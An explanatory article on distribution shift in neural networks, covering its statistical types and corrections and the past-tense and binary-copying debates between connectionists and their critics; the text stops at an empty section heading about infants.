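# Distribution shift in neural networks, from the connectionist models of the 1980s to today's large models

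## What distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it receives in use. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort messages that spammers have since rewritten, and a program that reads medical scans may be used in a hospital whose machines and patients differ from those where it was developed. Distribution shift can affect any statistical prediction, but it has long been a source of dispute in neural network research because a network's accuracy can collapse on unfamiliar inputs without any visible sign. Critics of connectionism, the research programme that since the 1980s has modelled the mind with networks of simple units that learn from examples, took such failures as evidence that networks do not acquire general rules. Defenders responded with larger networks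 and broader training data. Researchers still disagree about whether this has reduced the problem or moved it to inputs that even very broad training data leave out.

### How a network learns and what its test score measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph written as a list of numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a person. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first.

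Training requires examples with known answers. For a small batch of them, the training program computes the network's outputs, compares them with the correct ones and expresses the discrepancy as a single number, the error or loss L. It then has to find out how L would respond to a slight change in each weight. Backpropagation does this efficiently: it applies the chain rule of calculus at the output layer first and works backwards, so that one pass through the network yields the slope for every weight. Gradient descent uses these slopes to move each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

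w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for many batches, often millions. At no point does the procedure take account of inputs that are absent from the training data.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, which makes its error on them a poor guide to its quality. Developers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the error there. What they want to know is the expected error, the average loss over all the data that the distribution p could produce:

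R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed as p.

Here f is the trained network, x an input, y its correct output and ℓ the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the probability of a mistake. The test score is an average over a finite sample, and as the sample grows, it approaches R only for the distribution that supplied the test set. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues observe in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that most theoretical and empirical machine-learning research assumes one fixed distribution for both training and testing.

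Suppose a camera system has to decide whether a person is standing in the road, and it is wrong on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 90% of the images come from daytime, the expected error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A test set of 1,000 images with the same mix will give a figure close to that, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If an operator then installs the system on vehicles that drive as much by night as by day, the expected error rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, even though the network's error rates on day and night images haven't changed. A test set ten times the size, with the original mix, would only have given a more precise estimate of the 4.8%.

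### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and correct output. It always factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x),

the frequency of the input times the probability of each output given that input. Let p stand for the training distribution and q for the distribution in use. Distribution shift means that q(x, y) differs from p(x, y), and its kinds differ in which factor changes.

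In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), while the correct output for each input stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the standard collection on the subject, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit but, ignoring complications such as passive smoking, doesn't change the risk that goes with it. Similarly, the camera system may receive more night images, but the correct label for a person in the road is still "person".

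Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way, as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The frequency of each output, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each output, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms don't change. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 20% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, a patient with a fever has a 31% chance of having it; if half of patients have flu, that chance rises to 80%. A network trained on summer data will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in winter.

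The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a fairly easy way to correct for this kind of shift without new diagnoses. Developers first measure, on held-out data from the training distribution, how often the classifier mistakes each category for each other one. They then count how often it predicts each category on the new data, and solve a system of linear equations for the true new proportions. The method works only if the classifier was reasonably accurate to begin with and the new data contain no category that was missing from training.

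Concept shift is a change in the correct output for the same input, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The names of soft drinks vary by region in the United States, so a translation program may need a different word for the same drink depending on where the user lives. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over time. The textbook chapter also gives an extreme version in which, from tomorrow, everyone calls cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs would look the same as before, so only new labels could reveal the change.

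The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in a 2000 paper. In a comment at the end of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' 2009 volume, he recalls someone at a Tokyo workshop asking why it was called that. He replied that he had needed a title for the paper, and he took the question as proof that the name was not self-explanatory. He adds that statisticians had long known the wider phenomenon under names such as selection bias; the economist James Heckman had proposed a first solution to it in 1974. "Dataset shift", the older synonym for distribution shift, first appeared in the 2009 volume, according to *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). That survey found that the terms were used inconsistently. One paper defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which is close to the opposite of the usual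 meaning.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed stricter definitions based on causes. In their scheme, covariate shift applies to problems where the input causes the output, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift applies to problems where the output causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once, on the grounds that these are rarer than the others and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Such cases are hard, but it is doubtful that they are rarer, since a move to a new hospital can easily change the patients, the frequency of disease and how doctors diagnose it, all at once.

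### Reweighting, and the inputs it cannot reach

If only the frequencies have changed, the old data can still yield the new error. The method is importance weighting: each example counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in use than it was in training,

β(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Weighting the loss by β(x) makes its average over the training distribution equal to the average unweighted loss over the distribution in use, because p(x) cancels. In the camera example, a daytime image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Applying these weights to 1,000 held-out images with the original mix gives the following.

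| | Images | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 18 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Night | 100 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | | 160 |

The weighted error is 160 in 1,000, or 16%, which is the correct figure for the new conditions. Calculating it requires no labels for the new images. We can also use the same weights in training. Multiplying each example's loss by β makes a mistake on a night image count nine times as much as a mistake on a daytime image when gradient descent updates the network.

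In practice, the developer does not know q(x) or p(x). *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends estimating their ratio with a second classifier, trained to distinguish training inputs from inputs collected in use. An input's weight is close to 1 if the classifier cannot tell which group it came from, and high if the classifier confidently assigns it to the inputs collected in use. Capping the weights keeps a few examples from dominating.

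That danger grows quickly as night images become rarer. In the 2009 volume, Arthur Gretton and his co-authors give the effective size of a reweighted sample as n² divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 images above, the effective size is 360. If only 1% of the original images had been taken at night, each night image would need a weight of 50, and the effective size would drop to about 40. Those ten night images would account for half of the total weight.

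If the training data contains no night images, their weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined, so reweighting cannot be used. Night images lie outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives a non-zero probability. Gretton and his co-authors state that reweighting is valid only if the support of the distribution in use lies within the support of the training distribution. Otherwise the two errors can differ by any amount. A test set that also comes from daytime will show an error of 2% whether the system fails on 3% of night images or on 90%.

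The formal definition of covariate shift covers both a change in the mix of day and night and a change from photographs of cats and dogs to cartoons of them, which is the textbook chapter's own example. The first is a change in proportions that can be corrected with arithmetic, but the second requires extrapolation, which is prediction for inputs outside the region that the training examples cover. Interpolation is prediction between those examples. A network's outputs far from its training data depend on its architecture and the details of its training, because there were no training examples there to correct them. In 1998, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, drew a related line with his term "training space", which covers all inputs built only from feature values that occurred in training.

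The textbook chapter gives a real example of how easily such a gap arises. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the company collected blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, none of which has to do with the disease. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. Doctors would have used the test on older men who might or might not be ill, but the data contained no healthy older men. The chapter, written in part by people who had advised the company, expresses doubt that any conventional correction could have saved the project.

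Support is also harder to determine than the camera example suggests. It is a property of the distribution, but a developer has only a finite sample, and practically every new photograph differs from every old one. Shai Ben-David, a learning theorist, concludes in his comment for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that if the same input almost never occurs both in training and in use, assuming that p(y|x) stays fixed rules out almost nothing. Every training example could have the label 1 and every later example the label 0, and a single unchanging rule could still account for both. Learning carries over only if one also restricts which rules might be true, for instance by assuming that a straight line separates the classes reasonably well. For neural networks, this restriction comes from the architecture and the training method, and it is much harder to write down.

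Within the support, contributors to the 2009 volume disagreed about how much correction covariate shift needs. Storkey argued that a model that gets p(y|x) right everywhere doesn't need weighted training examples, because how often an input occurs doesn't affect its correct answer. Weighting helps when a model is too simple, such as a straight line that can't follow a whole curve. The weights then determine which part of the curve the line should fit. Masashi Sugiyama replied that very flexible models have errors of their own, and that developers need weighted error estimates to compare them fairly with simple ones. Gretton reported that with plenty of data and careful tuning, weighting made little difference and sometimes did harm.

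Storkey's argument is part of the case for larger networks. A network with enough capacity and enough night images can be accurate by day and by night, so the mix of day and night images no longer matters. Extra capacity does not help a network whose training data contain no night images.

### How large the error in use can become

Ben-David and colleagues asked what a developer can guarantee about the error in a new domain, where a domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Their result concerns decisions between two classes. Call the training domain the source S and the domain of use the target T. Let H be the set of classifiers from which training selects, for example all possible settings of the weights in a given network, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error of a classifier h in each domain. Then for every h in H

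ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The target error is at most the source error, plus a term for how much the inputs of the two domains differ, plus a term for how poorly the best single classifier does on both domains together. The second term, half of d_HΔH, compares how often two classifiers in H disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

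To prove the bound, let h⋆ be the classifier that achieves λ. Wherever h errs in the target, either h⋆ errs too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h⋆ plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half of d_HΔH. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

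For the camera system, a move from 90% daytime images to 50% can change any rate of disagreement by at most 40 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 4.8% + 40% + λ, while the true error is 16%. The second term reaches 100%, and the bound guarantees nothing, if all the training images are from daytime, all the images in use are from night, and H contains two classifiers that agree on every daytime image and on no night image. Swapping the names of cats and dogs leaves the second term at zero but raises λ to 1, because every classifier that is right before the swap is wrong after it.

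The bound gives only a maximum error, and a network may do far better. The second term makes the bound attractive in practice because developers can approximate it from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the closer the domains are. However, estimating from a finite sample adds a further term that grows with the capacity of H, and for networks with millions of weights that term is usually too large for the bound to be informative. λ also depends on the correct answers in the target domain, which the developer lacks.

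### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

The account so far assumes a network that starts from random weights and learns one task from one collection of data. Most large models now start with pretraining, in which they learn from very broad data, such as text or captioned images from the web, with a general objective such as predicting the next word. Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on a narrower task. For slow changes, such as the wear on a traffic camera's lens, *Environment and Distribution Shift* similarly recommends keeping the existing weights and making a few more updates on recent data. Zero-shot use means applying the model to a task without any training examples for that task.

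Pretraining widens the support of the training distribution. Images collected from across the web include streets at night, in snow and in cartoons, so inputs that lay outside the distribution of a small training set may lie inside that of a large one. But the larger distribution is hard to describe. A developer can look through 1,000 images from one camera and see that none are night scenes, but with billions of web pages it is hard to tell whether a test input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution, or whether the training data already contained the test item or a close copy of it, a fault known as contamination.

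## The past-tense network and unfamiliar verbs

In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland presented an early connectionist model in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. The network was trained on only 420 English verbs. It received the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a system could behave as if it followed a grammatical rule without containing one.

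The past tense was a good test because children seemed to learn it as a rule. Young children first use a few common forms correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed" and "goed", which they have probably never heard from adults, and only gradually return to the correct forms. They can also form the past tense of invented verbs. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jean Berko, children who were told that a man knew how to "rick" tended to say that he "ricked" yesterday. Many linguists concluded that children unconsciously learn the rule "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland replied with the example of a honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, without the rule being stated anywhere in the wax.

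### How the network coded and learned verbs

The network had to represent words of any length with a fixed set of units. Rumelhart and McClelland started from overlapping triples of sounds. "Came", which has three sounds, becomes (start, k, a), (k, a, m) and (a, m, end). With 35 distinct sounds there are 42,875 possible triples before counting word boundaries, which was far too many for the computers of the time. They instead described each triple by features of its sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air. They found that 460 such features were enough, and each triple switched on 16 of them. The coding also switched on most of the closely related features, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar-sounding verbs.

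One set of 460 units represented the verb and another set of 460 its past tense, with a weight between every input unit and every output unit. There were no layers in between. Output unit i added up the weights from the active input units,

net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j,

where a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 otherwise. It then switched on with probability

P(a_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net_i − θ_i)/T)),

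where θ_i is an adjustable threshold and T sets how random the response is. The learning rule was simpler than backpropagation. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to every weight from an active input unit and lowered the threshold by 1. If the unit was wrongly on, the program did the reverse. A separate decoding network assembled the active output features into a pronounceable word.

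Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 others, 334 of them regular. For roughly the next 20 rounds, the network produced forms such as "gived" more strongly than the correct irregular forms, which then slowly recovered. After 190 rounds on all 420 verbs, it made almost no errors on them. Children go through a similar sequence, but the timing of the network's errors depended on the sudden addition of so many regular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary grows.

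Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 rarer verbs held out from training. It got more than 90% of the features right, but a word with most of its features right can still be the wrong word. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only response above a threshold of strength. For 12 more, the network produced the correct form, usually alongside a wrong one, as when "mail" gave both "mailed" and "membled". For six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", it produced nothing above the threshold. Some of its errors were reasonable analogies, such as "slept" for "slip", and it also produced "wept" and "clung" correctly without having seen "weep" or "cling".

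Rumelhart and McClelland did not consider these failures serious, because the children in Berko's experiment had given the regular form of her invented verbs only 51% of the time.

### Pinker and Prince's objection

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique of the model. They praised the model as unusually explicit and testable but rejected the conclusion that rules were dispensable. They called that position "eliminative connectionism" and distinguished it from "implementational connectionism", which treats networks as the hardware on which rules run. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the same year that networks do not explain why anyone who can understand one thought can also understand closely related ones.

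Some of Pinker and Prince's objections concerned the coding of sounds. They argued, for example, that the network could not represent certain words. The network registers only whether a triple of consecutive sounds occurs in a word, not how many times. If letters stand for sounds, "banana" and "bananana" contain the same triples, so the network cannot tell them apart. Pinker and Prince also objected that the network could learn rules found in no human language.

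Another difficulty was that the network received only the sound of a verb, so it could not distinguish verbs that sound alike. The past tense of "fly" is normally "flew", but a baseball batter whose fly ball was caught "flied out". Pinker and his colleagues attributed this to grammar, because the baseball verb comes from a noun, "a fly". However, *The influence of semantics on past-tense inflection* (Ramscar, 2001) reported three experiments in which meaning had a decisive effect on how people inflected verbs that sound alike. If so, part of the problem was the network's input, and a network that also received a verb's meaning might choose the correct past tense.

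The objection most relevant to distribution shift was that the network generalised by similarity. According to Pinker and Prince, people can add -ed to a verb however odd it sounds. But the network should do worse on verbs that are less like those in its training data.

### Invented verbs, from "plip" to "ploamph"

Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested this prediction on people and on a copy of the network. They invented 60 verbs, half of which resembled English irregular verbs to varying degrees and half of which resembled regular ones to varying degrees. The first half ranged from "spling", which resembles "string" and "cling", to "nist", which is less like an irregular verb. In the second half, "plip" rhymes with "clip", "drip" and many others, "smaig" combines sound sequences that occur in no English verb, and "ploamph"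 breaks the rules of English pronunciation.

Twenty-four English speakers filled in blanks in sentences with the appropriate form of each invented verb. For half of the verbs, such as "spling", they were less likely to change the vowel, as in "splung", the further the verb was from a real irregular family. They nearly always added -ed to the other half. The network, retrained on 422 common verbs, behaved quite differently. The table shows how many verbs out of ten received the regular ending, and includes two control simulations.

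| Resemblance to regular verbs | Example | People (average) | Network, all verbs | Network, regular verbs only | Network, copying the verb unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | plip | 9.5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Intermediate | smaig | 9.2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Distant | ploamph | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Many of the network's errors were unlike anything a person would say. It produced "freezled" for "frilg", "leefloag" for "smeej" and "bro" for "ploanth". Even "slace", which rhymes with "race" and "place", came out as "fraced".

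In one control, the network learned only regular verbs and still did almost as badly on distant verbs, so irregular verbs were not the main cause of its errors. In another, Prasada and Pinker trained the network to repeat verbs unchanged. It could copy even the most unusual ones, so their strange sounds were not the obstacle either.

Prasada and Pinker's evidence about people is a little less clear. In two further experiments, participants rated the forms from 1 to 7 and gave lower ratings to the -ed forms of odd-sounding verbs, but they also gave lower ratings to the bare verbs. After adjusting for this, Prasada and Pinker found no significant additional effect of distance for regular forms, whereas irregular forms still became less acceptable with distance. Each experiment had about 20 participants, so they could have missed a small effect, and they accepted that one might exist.

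### Why similarity fails where a rule does not

A weight changes during training only if its input unit is active and its output unit is wrong. The final weights therefore reflect which features occurred together in the training verbs. "Stop" becomes "stopped" because earlier verbs ending in "-op" strengthened the relevant connections. The made-up verb "ploamph" activates combinations of features that no training verb contained, so training never adjusted their weights to produce a coherent answer together. Some of these weights favour parts of other verbs, and the decoder assembles the result into something like "freezled".

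Copying was easier because each input feature went with the same output feature in every training example. The past tense is less consistent, even for regular verbs, because -ed sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "started", and the right choice depends on combinations of features at the end of the verb. Prasada and Pinker also conceded that the coding added to the difficulty, because it marked features at the end of a word much more clearly than features in the middle, and adding -ed moves the end of the verb into the middle of the word.

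A rule avoids these problems because it operates on a variable, attaching -ed to any verb stem. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) gives the example of "fax" becoming "faxed". The stem's resemblance to other verbs doesn't matter, so "ploamph" is no harder than "plip". A separate step determines the pronunciation of the ending from the stem's last sound. Prasada and Pinker proposed that people have both an associative memory for irregular verbs and a rule that applies whenever memory supplies no answer.

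In the terms of the previous section, this is covariate shift beyond the support of the training distribution, so reweighting the training verbs could not have helped. In a later essay, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus describes the past-tense dispute, in which he worked with Pinker, as an early version of what researchers now call distribution shift. He compares cases like "ploamph" to an overturned double trailer on a road, which a driving system may fail to recognise because it has not seen one in that position.

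The comparison between network and rule is somewhat uneven, however. Prasada and Pinker trained a network on examples but did not build a program that had to discover the -ed rule from the same examples. A rule that someone has already stated will extend to every verb, but that doesn't explain how a learner arrives at that rule rather than one of the many others that fit 422 verbs equally well.

### Would more verbs or a better network have helped?

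Adults know thousands of verbs and the network knew about 420, but Prasada and Pinker gave two reasons to doubt that this difference fully explained its results. First, learning more English verbs would not expose the network to sounds that English forbids, and it made mistakes even on ordinary-sounding verbs like "plip", so a larger vocabulary might raise its scores without removing the decline. Second, children's vocabularies are closer in size to the network's, yet one boy, Abe, had added -ed at least once to 90% of the irregular verbs he used, and also produced "poonked" and "eat lunched".

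Others blamed the design of the network. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman added a hidden layer and trained their network on artificial verbs. When the training vocabulary was large, the network inflected 90% of new verbs correctly, but Prasada and Pinker observed that these verbs came from the same small region of possible sounds as the training verbs. Dana Egedi and Richard Sproat combined a hidden layer with a more realistic coding of sounds and tested their network on real English verbs. It got 62% of new regular verbs right and badly distorted another 25%, producing "wok" for "wink" and "conflafted" for "conflict". Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach gave their network a fixed pathway that copied the verb to the output. Prasada and Pinker thought this network would probably generalise well, but argued that its designers had built in a large part of the rule.

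Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate 25 years later and found it unclear which side had won. But they noted that the model had shifted language research towards the statistical patterns in what people hear.

The dispute resumed when Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), applied an encoder-decoder network to the past tense. One part reads the verb's sounds in order, and the other produces the past tense one sound at a time, referring back to the input. This design does away with the unordered triples and makes copying a stem much easier. The network inflected nearly all held-out regular verbs correctly, and Kirov and Cotterell concluded that it answered most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. It did answer those about the old coding. But held-out verbs from an English dictionary are in-distribution, so the result is little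 evidence of how the network would handle verbs like "ploamph".

Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network's responses to invented verbs resembled people's. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater examined this claim in *Are We There Yet?* (2019). They trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting weights and found that its agreement with people varied considerably from run to run. Even when they combined the runs, treating each as one participant, an older rule-based model matched the human data better.

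English also makes it hard to tell a rule from a preference for the most common pattern, because -ed is both the default and by far the most frequent ending. German makes this easier to test because it has several plural endings, and speakers extend some of the less frequent ones, such as -s, to new words. In *Inflecting When There's No Majority* (2020), Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez asked German speakers for plurals of invented nouns and compared their answers with those of an encoder-decoder network. The speakers' answers varied a great deal, and they used two of the endings more often for nouns that sounded unusual. The network extended the plural class that speakers produced most often, but it did not reproduce their variability or their greater use of those two endings for unusual nouns.

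### Invented words in large language models

Large language models are trained on far more words than any of these networks were, but a correct answer for an invented word still doesn't show how the model produced it. If nearly all similar words take the same ending, a rule and an analogy predict the same result. Valentin Hofmann, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues therefore studied a less regular part of English in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025). English turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness, as in "availability" and "selfishness". Adjectives in -able strongly favour -ity and those in -ish favour -ness, but adjectives in -ive and -ous vary.

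The study used GPT-J, an open language model whose training text is public. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simpler models to the words in that text, one that learns rules and an analogical one that compares a new word with stored examples. They checked which better predicted the endings GPT-J chose for invented adjectives. The two models did equally well where English is regular, but the analogical model was much more accurate where English varies. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words had occurred in its training text, even for the regular endings, which would not be expected if it applied a rule that ignores individual words.

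This is good evidence for analogy in one model and one small part of English grammar. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is small by current standards, so larger models may behave differently. The invented adjectives also had familiar endings, so they were more like "plip" than "ploamph". A system that has stored so many similar examples can give sensible answers to most new words by analogy, without learning a rule that would also work for words unlike those examples.

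## A network that could copy even numbers but not odd ones

The English past tense is a complicated test, because irregular verbs and the coding of sounds both affect the result. In 1998 Marcus used a much simpler task, copying a ten-digit binary number, which contains only 0s and 1s. His network had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, with one input and one output unit for each digit. When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible strings, it learned to copy every one. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. It still gave 0 as the last digit, so for a string of ten 1s it produced nine 1s and a 0.

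Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference. But when Marcus informally showed adults a list of five-digit even numbers, each paired with itself, they consistently expected 11111 to produce 11111. The rule "copy the first nine digits, then write 0" fits every training example as well as "copy all ten" does, so Marcus did not consider the network's answer wrong in any absolute sense. He argued that people and networks arrive at different rules from the same examples.

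Marcus found the same problem with sentences. He used a simple recurrent network, designed by the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, which reads one word at a time and predicts the next. It keeps a record of earlier words by feeding the previous activity of its hidden units back in with each new word. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to answer "blicket". The network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes predicted no word strongly, depending on its random starting weights.

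### What counts as outside the training space

Marcus defined the training space as the set of all inputs built only from feature values that occurred in training, including new combinations of those values. For example, the strings 0000000000 and 1111111110 together contain both values of each of the first nine digits, but only a 0 in the tenth place. Their training space therefore contains all 512 even ten-digit binary numbers and no odd ones.

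The boundary of the training space depends on how the network codes its inputs. If each word has its own unit, as in the rose network, every new word lies outside the space. If the units stand for letters, "blicket" lies inside it. Marcus thought the unfamiliar-sounding verbs in Prasada and Pinker's tests were probably outside the training space, although Prasada and Pinker had not separated verbs inside the space from those outside.

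Marcus argued that networks of this kind cannot succeed on inputs outside the space because of the way backpropagation changes their weights. He made no general claim about inputs inside the space, where a network can still fail.

### One weight update by hand

The weight from unit i to output unit j changes by

Δw_ij = η δ_j a_i, where δ_j = (t_j − o_j) o_j (1 − o_j).

Here η is the learning rate, a_i the activity of the sending unit, o_j the output and t_j the target output. In this simplified example, the network has no hidden layer, η is 0.5, and all weights start at 0, so every output starts at 0.5. The first training example is 1000000000. The first output should be 1, so its error signal δ is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The tenth output should be 0, so its error signal is −0.125.

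| Weight | η | Error signal | Activity of input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | +0.0625 |
| First input to tenth output | 0.5 | −0.125 | 1 | −0.0625 |
| Tenth input to tenth output | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

The weight in the last row should learn to copy the tenth digit. That digit is 0 in every even number, which multiplies the weight's update by 0, so the weight keeps its starting value however long training lasts. Meanwhile, training adjusts the weights from the other inputs to push the tenth output towards 0. When an odd number switches on the tenth input, the signal passes through an untrained weight.

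The formula for one output also doesn't include the target or activity of any other output, so the first nine output units can learn to copy perfectly without changing the weights that lead into the tenth. Marcus called the combination of these two facts training independence. Training independence also explains the sentence test, because "blicket" had never been the correct next word and its output unit had only learned to stay off.

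With a hidden layer, the outputs share some of what they learn, because the hidden units receive error signals from all ten. However, every update to the weights from the tenth input to the hidden layer is still multiplied by 0, and the tenth output's target is still 0 in every example.

### Familiar digits in an unfamiliar task

People might do better than these networks because they have far more experience. Marcus replied that more examples of the same kind would not help the networks. A network with one unit per word could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

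He also tested whether experience with a different task would help. He first trained the network to copy all ten digits of both even and odd numbers, and confirmed that it could. He then trained it to reverse strings, so that 11001 would become 10011, but used only even numbers. The network did not extend reversal to odd numbers. It failed for the same reason as before. A reversed even number always begins with 0, so the first output unit learns to stay off, and the weights from the tenth input don't change during the second task. People who are told that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H easily infer that S O C becomes C O S, and they can do the same with symbols they don't recognise.

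Marcus's claim was about what networks learn, not what they can represent. Anyone could set the weights by hand so that a network copies all ten digits correctly. One could also train a network with a single input and output to copy one digit, then apply it to each digit in the string. Marcus accepted that this would work, but he regarded it as a network implementation of the rule "copy each digit until the string is empty". This makes his position harder to refute, because he could say that any successful network contains a rule. He argued that his position was not circular because it makes a testable claim that ordinary backpropagation networks cannot learn such a rule from limited examples.

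He also did not think that coding words by shared features was a general solution. Suppose a network codes Arthur with units 1 and 2, Victoria with 3 and 4, Penny with 1 and 3, and Mike with 2 and 4. The answer "Arthur and Victoria" should turn on all four units, but "Penny and Mike" would produce the same pattern.

### Elman's deprived cats and the word "boy"

The same year, Elman replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that failures on new features were neither surprising nor a defect. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop brain cells that respond to them, and adult speakers of Japanese have difficulty distinguishing "r" from "l". In his view, a network whose tenth input is always 0 is in a similar position, while people in an experiment meet new combinations of features they already know well.

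This is a reasonable answer to the copying experiment but not to the reversal experiment, where the network had plenty of experience with the tenth digit and still could not use it in a new task. Elman also wrote that the weights from an unused input tend towards 0. As the worked example shows, backpropagation alone leaves these weights at their initial values. They shrink only if training also applies weight decay, which reduces weights slightly at each step.

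Elman considered another kind of generalisation more important, the use of a familiar word in a new grammatical position. He trained a simple recurrent network on 1,000 sentences from an artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences. The word "boy" occurred in the training sentences as a subject but never as a direct object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network gave little weight to "boy" as the next word after "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it predicted "boy" as an acceptable continuation. "Boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the hidden units responded to all four similarly, and the network extended the uses of the other words to "boy".

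With much more training on the same sentences, the network stopped making the prediction. Elman thought this was sensible, because a gap that persists through enough data may be a real feature of the language. For example, English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice".

Marcus had obtained a similar result and interpreted it differently. His network learned that John and Bill love Mary and Susan. Given "John blickets", it activated "Mary" and "Susan" about equally, at around 0.70. He then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, and "Mary" became a less and less likely continuation. A person who heard that sentence repeatedly would not conclude that "John blickets Mary" was ungrammatical. Marcus concluded that the network's initial prediction was right for the wrong reason.

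An argument in his 1998 paper also applies to Elman's result, although he did not write it as a reply. Elman's network could treat "boy" like "girl" because both belong to a category it had already learned. Sharing a category is not enough for a one-to-one mapping, in which every input has its own output. The answer to "a blicket is a" is "blicket", which has never been the answer before, so the network cannot infer it from similar words. Marcus gave surnames as another example, since the child of Mr Bfltspk is called Bfltspk. Elman's simulation showed that networks can generalise in an interesting way, but it did not test a mapping of this kind.

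In *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, the computer scientist Hadley (2001) doubted that the blicket test supported Marcus's argument. "Blicket" consists entirely of familiar sounds and letters, so people who complete the sentence may not be leaving their own training space. Hadley was more impressed by how quickly people answer. They can continue a pattern such as "rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" with new words after a few seconds, which he considered too fast for the brain to retrain its connections. He inferred that they combine skills they already have, and argued that the proper challenge was to build a network that could complete such patterns as a side effect of earlier training.

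### Seven-month-old infants and repeated syllables

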